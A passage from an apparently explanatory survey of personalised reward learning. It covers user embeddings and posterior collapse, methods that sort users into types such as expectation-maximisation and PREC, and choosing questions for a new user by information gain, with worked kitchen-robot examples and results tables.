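VPL can fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes returns the same curve for every user, whatever their answers. The reward network then ignores z, and every user gets the same reward function. This failure is called posterior collapse, and it is a known problem in other models with this kind of encoder.

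Kim and Kim give two likely causes. Early in training, noisy answers about complex text produce unreliable embeddings, so the reward network learns to ignore them. The network can also predict many answers from the options alone. Once the network ignores the embedding z, z no longer improves any prediction, and even a tiny penalty makes every user's curve match the population's. In their experiments, this happened with a penalty weight β as low as 0.0000003.

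The remedy came from comparing encoders that had collapsed with ones that hadn't. The researchers created an opposite for each user by reversing all of the user's answers. A collapsed encoder returned the same curve for both, while a working one returned a mean with the opposite sign and about the same spread for the opposite user. In the kitchen example, reversing Ana's answers would move her from z = −1 towards Ben's z = 1.

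Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) trains the encoder to produce this mirror image by adding a penalty that is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two spreads have the same pattern. SPL then bends the bell curve into a more flexible shape, using the part of the encoder's output that reverses with the answers to shift the curve and the part that stays the same to stretch it. The reward network gives the embedding more influence when the user's preferences are clearer.

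All the tests used language models. The table shows results for the larger of two models on data with four types of scripted user, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. A number in the embedding is active if its mean varies noticeably between users.

| Method | Accuracy | Active numbers in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 57.1% | 0% |
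| SPL | 62.2% | 96% |

On this dataset, VPL collapsed at every value of β and with both models. With only two types of user, it often kept an active embedding but was no more than about 0.1 points better than a single reward, whereas SPL was about one point better. An active embedding is therefore necessary for personalisation but doesn't guarantee much of it.

It isn't clear how often robots would have this problem. In Poddar and colleagues' experiments, the simulated robots went to different places for different users, so the embeddings can't have collapsed. Those reward networks took short lists of positions as input, though, and a network that takes camera images may be more at risk. A designer can check by reversing a user's answers and seeing whether the embedding changes. Training on reversed answers is more questionable for a robot, because it invents unrealistic users who lack preferences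 everybody shares, such as not wanting to be hit by the robot.

### Combining the evidence from several answers

Some answers reveal more than others, and an encoder should give them more weight. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, built this into their method, VRF. The encoder turns each answer into its own bell curve, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and then multiplies the curves. The product is another bell curve, with

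mean = Σ(μᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)  and  variance = 1 / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

Suppose one of Cleo's answers suggests z = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another suggests z = −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The first answer counts four times as much, so the combined estimate is (4 × 1 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.45. A simple average would be 0.25.

The hierarchical model uses the same rule to combine answers with the population mean. However, the combined uncertainty depends only on the uncertainty of each answer, so it shrinks even when the answers contradict each other. If one answer pointed firmly to z = −1 and another equally firmly to z = 1, the robot would be more confident than before that Cleo is average. It might do better to conclude that she wants different things in different situations, or that the model doesn't fit her.

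VRF then compares the user's curve with a small set of shared curves, each with its own reward function. The closer the user's curve is to a shared curve, the more weight that curve's reward function gets, and the weights add up to 1. VRF therefore models each user as a blend of typical preferences. This keeps the estimate sensible when there are few answers, but VRF can't represent a user whose preferences are more extreme than the most extreme of the shared reward functions.

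VRF also makes less confident predictions when the shared reward functions give different reward gaps between two options. Suppose the shared functions are Ana's and Ben's, and Cleo's weight on each is one half. Her average reward gap is 0.4 in favour of the wide pass, which would normally give a 60% probability that she prefers it. VRF divides the gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance between the two functions' gaps, here 1.44. This lowers the probability to 58%, close to the 57% that comes from averaging Ana's and Ben's probabilities.

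Lee and colleagues tested the method only on language models. The table shows its accuracy for new users. PersonalLLM uses simulated users, while the other two datasets record real people's choices.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most varied users | TL;DR, summaries | PRISM, chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
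| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VPL did worse than a single reward on all three datasets, and LoRe did worse on two. A user embedding can therefore make a system less accurate for new people than it would be without personalisation. VRF did better than a single reward on all three datasets, but only by one or two points on real people's choices. Eldagla and colleagues also found little personal signal in PRISM, so there may be little more to gain from that dataset.

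Multiplying the curves accounts for little of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues replaced the product with a simple average, accuracy for new users fell by between 0.1 and 1.0 points. Keeping the shared curves well apart mattered much more on PersonalLLM, where accuracy fell by 3.7 points without it. The method is most useful when the user has said very little. On PRISM, its lead over the best alternative was largest after a single answer, at 1.9 points. Its predicted probabilities were also more reliable there than those of a single reward, which would help a robot decide whether to ask another question. VRF finds a new user's weights in under a millisecond, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods that use gradient steps, but the difference hardly matters for a robot that waits several seconds for each answer.

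### Learning the features from something else

All these methods learn the shared part of the model from training users' preferences, which *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues is the wrong source. If none of the training users cares whether the robot carries a cup upright, nothing in training leads the network to represent the cup's angle, and a new user who does care will have to teach it from scratch. The network may also represent the wrong feature, such as closeness to the window instead of speed, if the quick passes in the training data usually happen near the window.

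Their alternative is to ask people which behaviours are similar. The robot shows three movements, and the user picks the two that are most alike. Somebody who wants the cup upright and somebody who doesn't care can give the same answer, so the data should depend less on anyone's particular preferences. A network then turns each movement into a short list of features. For two similar movements A and P and a different one N, training minimises

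max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + margin, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists of features. The loss is zero once N is further from A than P is, by at least the margin. Afterwards, the robot learns each user's reward from ordinary preference queries, using these features.

Bobu and colleagues compared the two sources of data on a small simulated grid and a simulated seven-jointed arm. Scripted users cared about four features, such as the distance to a laptop. Each method received the same number of answers for learning features, up to 1,000, and the researchers then measured how well the features worked for 20 new reward functions. With 1,000 answers, similarity questions gave the best results in both settings. Features trained on preferences often did worse than those from a network with random weights, which contained no misleading patterns. But similarity questions also need plenty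 of data, since the features they produced for the arm were useless with only 100 answers.

More training users didn't always help. On the grid, features trained on 10 users' preferences were better than features trained on 50, because splitting the same 1,000 answers among 50 users left only 20 per user instead of 100. Barreto and colleagues' bound favours many people with one answer each, but it doesn't account for the features also having to be learned from those answers.

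The researchers then asked ten people, most with a technical background, to each answer 100 similarity questions and 100 preference queries about the simulated arm. Features trained on the similarity answers were twice as good as random ones at predicting the two features that mattered. They also predicted people's preferences better than random features did, though by a smaller margin than in simulation, and worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. But the researchers had told participants which two features to consider and what to prefer. They also didn't test features trained on preferences in this study, so the evidence that such features transfer badly comes only from simulation.

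Barreto and colleagues' results seem to contradict it, since their features came from preferences and worked for 500 new users. The amount of data probably explains the difference. They trained on 192,000 labelled comparisons, about 3,200 per training user, while Bobu and colleagues' simulated users gave between 20 and 100 each when the total was 1,000. Preferences may be a poor source of features for a laboratory with a thousand answers, though a good one for a company with many users and long records.

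Users also get nothing in return for answering similarity questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) collected comparable data while people did something they wanted to do. The 25 participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. They chose from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements to show, for example, that the robot was searching. They could browse up to 100 options at a time and try any of them on the robot.

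CLEA treats the options a person tried as similar to each other and different from the ones they ignored. It trains the features with the same loss as SIRL, using two options from one group and one from the other. Each participant tried about 73 options and spent nine seconds on each, while a preference query took 27 seconds.

The researchers tested the features on 42 new people, who ranked signals from worst to best. They fitted a weighted sum of the features to each person's rankings and measured how closely it matched the person's favourite signal, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. CLEA, alone or combined with a standard method that learns to reconstruct the signals, gave the best features in 13 of 15 comparisons. With eight features for sounds, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. The methods differed less when the researchers used a larger neural network,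 and for head movements CLEA's features then predicted people's choices no better than random features.

This is the only experiment here that tested learned features on a physical robot with new people who had their own real preferences. It didn't compare them with features trained on preferences, so it doesn't settle the disagreement with VPL. The data also reflect preferences, because people mostly try what appeals to them, although many of the options they tried had little to do with their final choice. Dennler and colleagues warn that people who already know a robot well may have no reason to explore.

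SIRL and CLEA supply features but don't learn which combinations of weights on them are common among users, so the robot still has no prior over a new user's reward. A designer who also has preference answers from training users could fit a hierarchical prior to those users' weights. The robot would then start from what most people want, and it would not have to learn the features from those answers alone.

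## Sorting users into a small number of types

A user embedding can take any value, so a robot can treat every user slightly differently. A simpler prior assumes that users fall into a few types and that everyone of a given type has the same reward function. The robot then only has to learn which type a new user belongs to. The kitchen robot had a prior like this when it assumed that Cleo was like Ana, like Ben or halfway between them.

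Statisticians call this a mixture prior. With K types,

P(a user's answers) = ρ₁ × P(answers | type 1) + … + ρ_K × P(answers | type K)

where ρ₁ is the share of the population that belongs to type 1. In Cleo's case the types were already known. A designer who has only the training users' answers must work out both the types' reward functions and who belongs to which type. Either would be easy if the other were known.

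### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation, which can also fit a hierarchical prior, solves the problem by alternating between the two unknowns:

1. Choose K, and start with K different guesses at a reward function and equal shares.
2. For each training user, calculate the probability of that user's answers under each type and multiply it by the type's share. Scale the results to add up to 1. These are the user's membership probabilities.
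3. Refit each type's reward function to everyone's answers, counting each user in proportion to their membership of that type. Set each type's share to its average membership.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose five users each choose five times between the quick pass and the wide pass. The designer starts by guessing that type A picks the quick pass 60% of the time and type B 40%. If a user picked the quick pass four times, their choices have a probability of 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.052 under type A and 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 0.015 under type B, so the user has a 77% probability of belonging to type A.

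| Quick passes out of five | Membership of type A, round 1 | Round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 77% | 94% | over 99% |
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 97% |
| 1 | 23% | 5% | 3% |
| 0 | 12% | 1% | under 1% |

After the first refit, type A picks the quick pass 73% of the time and type B 29%, and by the end these figures are 80% and 11%. The types move apart because each is refitted mostly to its own members. The user who picked the quick pass three times out of five ends up almost entirely in type A, although that person's answers are close to evenly split.

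The result depends on the starting guesses. If both types started with the same reward function, every user would be split equally between them and the types would stay identical. Designers therefore run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result that makes the users' answers most probable.

### Types of demonstrator

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) applied this method to inverse reinforcement learning in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. One of their examples was surveillance of a train station, where travellers buy tickets and go to their trains while people collecting passengers wait somewhere visible. In their version, step 2 uses the probability of each action in a demonstration, and step 3 runs inverse reinforcement learning with a separate weight for each demonstration.

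The robot handles a new demonstration as it handled Cleo's answers. It uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each type, then follows the best policy for the average reward.

The researchers first tested the method on 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. Five came from a demonstrator who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm separated the two, and gave an ambiguous path a 30% chance of coming from the puddle-avoider. In a driving simulator, one person acted out four driving styles, including driving safely and hitting every car. The robot learned the reward behind a new demonstration better when it used the types than when it used that demonstration alone or treated all the drivers as one. These tests are good evidence that the algorithm can find groups that exist, but the researchers had created the groups themselves.

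The designer also had to choose K. Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) removed that requirement by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that always gives some probability to an unseen type. After M demonstrations, the next one belongs to an existing type with n members with probability n / (M + α), and to a new type with probability α / (M + α). If 14 of 20 earlier demonstrations were like Ben's and six were like Ana's, and α = 1, the prior probabilities are 67% for Ben's type, 29% for Ana's and 5% for a new one.

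Choi and Kim fit the model with a form of Metropolis-Hastings that proposes moving a demonstration to another type or to a new one with a randomly drawn reward function. It also proposes small changes to each type's reward function. The final estimate for a new user includes a reward function fitted to that user alone, so someone unlike all the training users doesn't have to be assigned to an existing type.

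Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated highway with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each. The table shows how much value an agent lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

| Method | Types found, on average | Loss on training demonstrations | Loss on new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration on its own | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Expectation-maximisation, K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
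| Expectation-maximisation, K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Expectation-maximisation often merged two drivers when K was set to the true number of styles, and it lost ten times as much value as learning from each demonstration alone. Even the Dirichlet process reduced the loss on new demonstrations by only about a fifth. Badly fitted types can therefore be much worse than no prior, and well-fitted types may help only a little when each demonstration is already informative.

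Later work improved the fitting. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gets better starting guesses by first grouping demonstrations with similar features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a neural network whose first layers are shared by all types, and adds types as the data require. However, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) points out that most methods for multiple intentions still handle only a limited set of discrete states, which rules out most robot arms.

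### Types of co-worker

The best evidence that real people fall into types comes from factory tasks. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) studied 18 people who placed screws for a robot to drill. Each person first swapped roles with the robot to show how they wanted the drilling done. An algorithm grouped these demonstrations by which action tended to follow which, then learned a reward function for each group.

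The algorithm found two types of workers. "Safe" workers wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and "efficient" workers wanted each screw drilled immediately. When the researchers left out one person at a time, the algorithm agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. In simulations where workers departed from their own demonstrations, a robot that had learned only from the worker's three demonstrations did worse as the departures increased, while the robot that used types was unaffected.

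The robot's planning method treated the state of the task as known and the person's type as uncertain, so the robot could wait for more evidence before acting. In a second task, a worker started walking right and then turned left, and the robot stayed still until it was confident which side of a box the worker wanted to reach.

In a larger test in 2015, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues learned four user types from 15 people and tested them on others, 30 of whom were included in the analysis (*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*). An industrial robot held a box while the participant refinished its surface. Participants found the robot better at anticipating their actions than one they commanded by voice, and more responsive than one whose types and rewards were written by an expert.

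The task took 103 seconds on average with learned types and 107 with voice commands, which was not a significant difference. Voice commands were faster in a position where the right movements were obvious, and slower in two others. Some participants preferred to stay in control.

The 2015 results are good evidence that a robot can identify a new person's type while working with them. They are weaker evidence about lasting differences between people, because the researchers told participants where to stand, and the best box position depended on where they stood.

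### Same ranking, different ratings

Two people can agree on which behaviour is best and still rate it differently. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) give the example of two patients who respond to treatments in the same way but report pain on different scales. In their model, users of the same type therefore share only a ranking of the options. The model is for bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option, sees a noisy rating, and tries to lose as little as possible while learning.

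For each type, their algorithm finds the average ratings that best fit the user's data without breaking that type's order. Types that fit well become more probable. The algorithm then draws a type at random according to these probabilities and picks that type's favourite option.

Suppose Cleo rates the quick pass 3, the middle pass 4 and the wide pass 5, and the noise in her ratings has a standard deviation of 1. Ben's order fits perfectly. Under Ana's order, the best fit is a rating of 4 for everything, which misses two of Cleo's ratings by one point each. If the two types started out equally probable, Ben's type now has a probability of 73%. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would give the same result.

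In simulations with five types and ten options, this method did slightly worse than one that knew every type's exact average ratings when all users of a type shared a scale, and better when their scales differed. It gave similar results on simulated users based on real film ratings. Its advantage over learning from scratch shrank as the number of types grew, and each user gave 200 ratings, far more than a robot could ask for.

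### PREC: types from sparse and noisy labels

The comparison of shared, separate and grouped policies by Kim and colleagues used a method called PREC, which adapts expectation-maximisation to neural networks and very little data per user. It has four steps:

1. Train an encoder on everyone's recorded robot movements, ignoring the labels. The encoder turns each state and action into 128 numbers, and learns by predicting how the state will change next. Its weights then stay fixed.
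2. Give each of K types a small reward network that takes the encoder's output. A clip's score is its average reward, and an S-shaped curve turns the score into the probability that a user of that type labels the clip "good".
3. Assign each user to the type that best explains their labels, then retrain the reward networks. Repeat this eight times.
4. Train one policy for each type.

The first step lets the encoder learn from a large pool of movements without being affected by labelling mistakes. In step 3, a type may temporarily have only one or two members, so its network could memorise their few labels. Kim and colleagues prevent this with a "leaky" assignment, in which a user counts fully towards their own type and 5% towards every other. They proved that each round improves a single objective or leaves it unchanged, so the process converges, though not necessarily to the best grouping.

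The leak is a form of partial pooling, and it affects small groups most. With 30 users, a type with two members gets 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 users' worth of outside labels, or 41% of its training weight. For a type with 15 members, the share is 5%. The leak therefore reduces overfitting in a small group by pulling its reward towards everyone else's.

The researchers tested the grouping on 30 scripted users with 50 labelled clips each, on four simulated walking and running robots. They measured the result with the silhouette score, which compares each user's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 is ideal, and a negative score means that users are typically closer to another group.

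| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Train a network for each user, then group | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fit each user's weights on the true features, then group | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's lead grows with the number of groups, even over a method that was given the list of features the users cared about. With five groups, PREC also led on the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, scoring 383 against 187 for the best alternative. Learning each user's reward separately and then grouping the users works badly because the separate rewards are unreliable.

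The researchers then measured how well the resulting policies served the users, with 50 labels each on two of the robots and 100 on the others. A user's welfare is their own score for the robot's behaviour, between 0 and 1. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises inequality. For example, two users with scores of 0.5 have a Nash welfare of 0.5, while two with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.3. The table averages PREC's results with two, three and five types.

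| Simulated robot | Mean | Nash | Worst-off 30% | Worst-off 30% without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 0.798 | 0.785 | 0.574 | 0.565 |
| Ant, with four legs | 0.468 | 0.427 | 0.165 | 0.146 |
| Hopper, with one leg | 0.766 | 0.753 | 0.585 | 0.553 |
| Walker2d, with two legs | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.481 | 0.364 |

The leak helped the worst-off users on all four robots, most of all on Walker2d. Kim and colleagues compare PREC with other methods in graphs, without giving exact numbers. PREC with three or five types outperformed a single shared policy, separate policies, and two methods that learn a vector for each user, one of them Variational Preference Learning. It had the highest mean, worst-off and Nash welfare on every robot when the labels were accurate, and mostly kept its lead when they were noisy.

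The comparison with user vectors is only weak evidence against them, because the researchers had to rebuild both methods for good-or-bad labels. PREC's advantage over separate rewards depends on the amount of data. On Hopper, PREC did much better with 10 to 50 labels per user, but with 500 labels the separate rewards gave the highest mean and Nash welfare. Pooling did as well as any other method for the worst-off users when labels were few, but its performance for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels.

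The tests involved no real people or physical robots, and the 30 scripted users were also PREC's training users. The welfare results therefore show how well types serve users who helped define them, but not how many answers a new user would need to give.

### Why a company may want few policies

Kim and colleagues also use types because a company may have to validate every policy before people use it. Their example is the powered exoskeleton, a motorised brace worn over paralysed or weakened legs. The manufacturer would have to check 1,000 policies if each of 1,000 patients had their own learned policy, but only five if the patients were sorted into five types.

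US rules support the concern. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw makes these exoskeletons prescription devices and requires software verification and validation. The order that created the category (Federal Register, 2015) lists instability, falls and the resulting injuries among the risks, and requires clinical testing to reduce them.

The argument has since weakened. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) summarised, lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan of future changes. The plan can cover automatic updates and adaptations to a single patient, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer must describe how it will develop and validate each change and assess the risks, but it doesn't need a new submission for changes that follow the plan. The manufacturer could therefore seek approval for a personalisation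 method instead of a fixed set of policies. Testing five policies thoroughly is still easier than showing that an adaptation procedure is safe for every patient. For a kitchen robot, which isn't a medical device, the case for few policies rests more on the company's own testing costs.

### Users who fit no type

Sorting users into types works poorly for anyone who falls between or outside the types, because the robot assigns them the nearest one. Suppose Ana wants the robot to pass her at a distance of 0.4 m, Ben wants 1.0 m, and a new user wants 0.7 m. If the robot has only Ana's and Ben's policies, it will always pass the new user 0.3 m too close or too far away. A robot with a hierarchical prior would also start with a wrong guess, but its estimate would approach 0.7 m as the user answered more questions.

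Extra answers can even make the robot confident in the wrong type. For example, a user with the halfway weights picks the wide pass 60% of the time, but the robot might consider only Ana's type (31%) and Ben's (83%), with equal starting probabilities. After 50 answers, there is about a 43% chance that the robot is at least 95% sure the user is like Ben, and about a 34% chance that it is equally sure the user is like Ana, depending on random variation in the answers.

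The designer can reduce the problem by letting users vary within a type. Each type then has its own mean and spread, and the robot pulls its estimate for a user partway towards the mean of their probable type (partial pooling). Nikolaidis and colleagues suggested a similar approach as future work, where the robot starts with the policy for a person's type and refines it as they work together. Adapting to each person in this way gives up the advantage of having only a few policies to validate.

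### Choosing the number of types

More types always fit the training answers at least as well, so the designer needs some way to penalise them. In their 2014 study, Nikolaidis and colleagues tried every K from 2 to 10, with 20 random starts for each, and kept the one with the highest Bayesian information criterion:

log P(answers) − ½ × (number of parameters) × log(number of data points)

For the kitchen robot, each extra type adds three parameters, two reward weights and a share of the users. With 200 users as the data points, an extra type must therefore raise the log probability of the answers by more than 1.5 × log 200 = 7.9. In 2015, the researchers instead added types until another one no longer made the groups much tighter. In PREC, the company sets the number of types, K, according to how many policies it can manage.

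If K is too high, some types are near copies. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set K to 5 for their two puddle-crossers and got two distinct policies and three duplicates. Duplicates do little harm when there is plenty of data, but with few users they leave less data to fit each type. If K is too low, a type combines people who want different things, and its reward predicts its members' answers poorly. Predictions can also be poor when K is right but the algorithm has stopped at a bad grouping, as it did with Choi and Kim's three drivers. Running it again from other starting points, and with a larger K, helps to distinguish the two causes. Starting with too many types is usually safer, because a designer can merge duplicates afterwards but must refit the model to separate people it has combined.

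## Questioning a new user

Whichever form the prior takes, the robot can act on it from the first minute in a new kitchen and ask questions as it works. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give a procedure that starts from the user's own demonstrations. It needs little change to start from a population prior:

1. Take the population prior as the first estimate of the user's reward. If the user has demonstrated the task, update the estimate with the demonstration.
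2. Act on the estimate by choosing the behaviour with the best expected reward.
3. For each possible query, calculate how much the robot can expect to learn from the answer, and subtract the cost of asking.
4. If no query is worth its cost, stop asking.
5. Otherwise ask the best one, update the estimate with Bayes' rule and go back to step 2.

The third step requires a measure of uncertainty. A hierarchical prior, a mixture of types, and an embedding with a standard deviation each provide one, but a meta-learned starting point doesn't.

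### What a question is worth

Suppose the kitchen robot has to decide where to wait between jobs. Among earlier users, 70% wanted it in the doorway, 20% wanted it next to them on the left, and 10% wanted it next to them on the right. Entropy measures how uncertain the robot is about a new user:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

For these shares, H is 1.16 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer. An equivalent formula is easier to use:

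information gain = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty if it knew the user's type)

The robot could ask, "Doorway or next to you?" If nobody makes mistakes, the answer is "doorway" with probability 0.7, so its entropy is 0.88 bits. A user's type determines the answer, so the answer has no entropy once the type is known, and the information gain is the full 0.88 bits.

The robot could instead ask, "Left or right?" The 70% of users who want it in the doorway don't care, so they pick at random. The robot therefore expects "left" with probability 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55, an entropy of 0.99 bits. But the random picks account for 0.70 bits of that, so the answer gives only 0.29 bits of information about the user's preference.

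The robot therefore asks about the doorway first. If the user says "next to me", the question about sides would now provide 0.92 bits, so the robot asks it next, after a delay of only one question. Mistakes make the delay longer. The table shows the gain in bits if users who have a preference answer wrongly 20% of the time.

| Answers so far | Doorway or next to you? | Left or right? |
|---|---|---|
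| None | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| "Next to me" once | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| "Next to me" twice | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The robot now asks about the doorway twice before it asks about sides. If it can ask only two questions, it never finds out which side the user wants, and it stands on the left because that preference is more common. Information gain is an average over the population, so a question scores badly if most users have no preference, however much it matters to the rest. Information gain also doesn't measure how much is at stake for the user. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of someone who feels unsafe with a robot on their left, but the question about sides would score the same if the preference were only a matter of taste.

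Part of the problem is that the robot looks only one question ahead. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so most robots choose greedily. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, offered a proof that greedy choices come close to the best sequence. The 2020 paper, by several of the same authors, acknowledges that information gain has no such guarantee when later questions depend on earlier answers. The guarantee would require questions to lose value as answers come in, but in the example the value of the question about sides rises from 0.29 to 0.92 bits.

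*Preference Construction* (2025) plans further ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible questions and follow-ups from the current state. Such a planner could consider a follow-up that only a minority of users needs, but it would still aim to reduce average uncertainty. To protect rare users, a designer has to give their outcomes extra weight or reserve some questions for them.

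*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) treats each training user, rather than each type of user, as a candidate. It starts with equal weights on all candidates and picks the comparisons that best reveal which training users the new user resembles.

### Learning in advance which preferences go together

A question is more useful if its answer also reveals preferences that the robot hasn't asked about. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that uses this principle to personalise a chatbot's explanations. The results therefore aren't evidence about robots, but the method would be easy to apply to them.

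CAPE first learns how preferences correlate from complete profiles of other users. The main version is a Bayesian linear regression with about 12,000 parameters, all of which stay fixed during questioning of a new user. After each answer, CAPE updates its estimate of the user and selects the next question by information gain or by the uncertainty of the predicted answer. For example, someone who rejects a conversational tone probably likes formality, so that person's next question is about formal definitions, while someone who likes the tone gets a question about humour.

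The researchers tested CAPE on four kinds of problem, with 50 simulated users for each. Each user cared about only two to four features of an explanation, and CAPE could ask about 15. The table shows how well the final explanations suited users after five questions. A score of 0 means no better than a generic explanation, and 100 means as good as an explanation based on the user's whole profile.

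| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Questions learned by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise the comparison with reinforcement learning, which averages 68.5 to CAPE's 80.8. CAPE also needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer questions to reach the same score. But reinforcement learning is a weak baseline, because on three of the four problem types it did worse than asking no questions. It tended to settle on a fixed list of questions, and in mathematics it asked everyone the same ones.

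The comparison with the population average is more useful to a robot designer. The average alone scored 75.5, and five questions added about five points, so most of the benefit came from knowing what people usually want. Choosing the questions carefully mattered even less, since six random questions worked as well as five chosen ones. Choosing helped more in Variational Preference Learning, where chosen questions did as well as twice as many random ones. CAPE did need the links it had learned between preferences. When the researchers removed them, scores stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the system asked.

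The simulated users answered consistently, and a language model judged the explanations. Real people's answers would be noisier, and their preferences might not correlate as strongly.

### Questions that people can answer

An answer is useful only if the person can tell the options apart. Suppose a robot knows only that someone's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 m/s. Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a robot trying to halve the range would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is better, which nobody can judge. Hejna and Sadigh's participants also had trouble telling the options apart in queries that were supposed to be informative. Volume removal, the rule many robots used at the time to choose queries, gives the best possible score to a query with two identical options because the answer is completely unpredictable. Information gain subtracts the user's own uncertainty about the answer,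 so identical options score zero.

The researchers tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and with 12 people on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and on the simulated ones they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. In a separate simulation, an "about equal" button reduced the number of wrong answers. The model behind the button assumes that people can't perceive small differences in reward. With the researchers' setting, a user would press the button 46% of the time when two options are equally good.

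Answering many questions is tiring, even when each one is easy. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* measured this burden on ten adults (average age 45) with partial or complete paralysis. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences using three methods, in random order. After each method, they rated its difficulty on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire covering factors including mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration.

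| Method | Average time | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations |
| Own words | 6 min 16 s | Commented on each phase of the task, in 73 words on average |
| Comparing pairs | Stopped at 30 min | Completed about 41 of 153 comparisons |

Participants found comments much less tiring than comparisons on every part of the workload scale. Comments also seemed less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, though they took two minutes longer. Language models turned the comments into rules for the robot, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what participants had said.

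The study is good evidence that people with paralysis shouldn't have to compare every possible pair. It is weaker evidence against preference queries in general, because a robot with a prior wouldn't ask 153 of them. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds each, ten well-chosen queries would take just over seven minutes, not much longer than the comments took. The study also shows only which method was less tiring, not which taught the robot more, because the researchers didn't compare the behaviour each method produced.

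A robot can also learn by doing its job in slightly different ways. In Silver, Jenamani and colleagues' *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025), the designer writes fixed constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and the robot learns further constraints that describe the user's wishes. When allowed to explore, the robot considers only plans that satisfy every fixed constraint and picks the one with the highest average entropy about whether the user's wishes will be met. For a single wish, the entropy is highest when the robot estimates a 50% chance that the user will approve.

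This rule uses only the first half of the information-gain formula. The rule and the full formula agree if users always answer consistently, but a robot using entropy alone could keep exploring something the user has no preference about. In three simulated household tasks, the entropy rule still led to better personalisation than exploring at random or always repeating what had worked.

The researchers then ran a web study in which 60 people planned five meals with a feeding robot. The robot chose where to put the plate, which dip to use, how the person should signal for the next bite and whether to speak. After each meal, participants gave their own choices and said whether the arm would block their view. From the second meal on, they preferred the personalised plan to one that ignored their feedback. Their tastes varied widely, with 29 different sequences of dips among them.

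The result shows that a few answers per meal can noticeably improve a robot's choices. However, only 13 of the 60 participants had ever been fed as adults, and all 60 judged pictures and descriptions on a screen. One participant also had a fifth meal with the physical robot. The robot had no population prior, but a language model kept it from suggesting peanut butter with chips.

### Demonstrations, corrections and ratings

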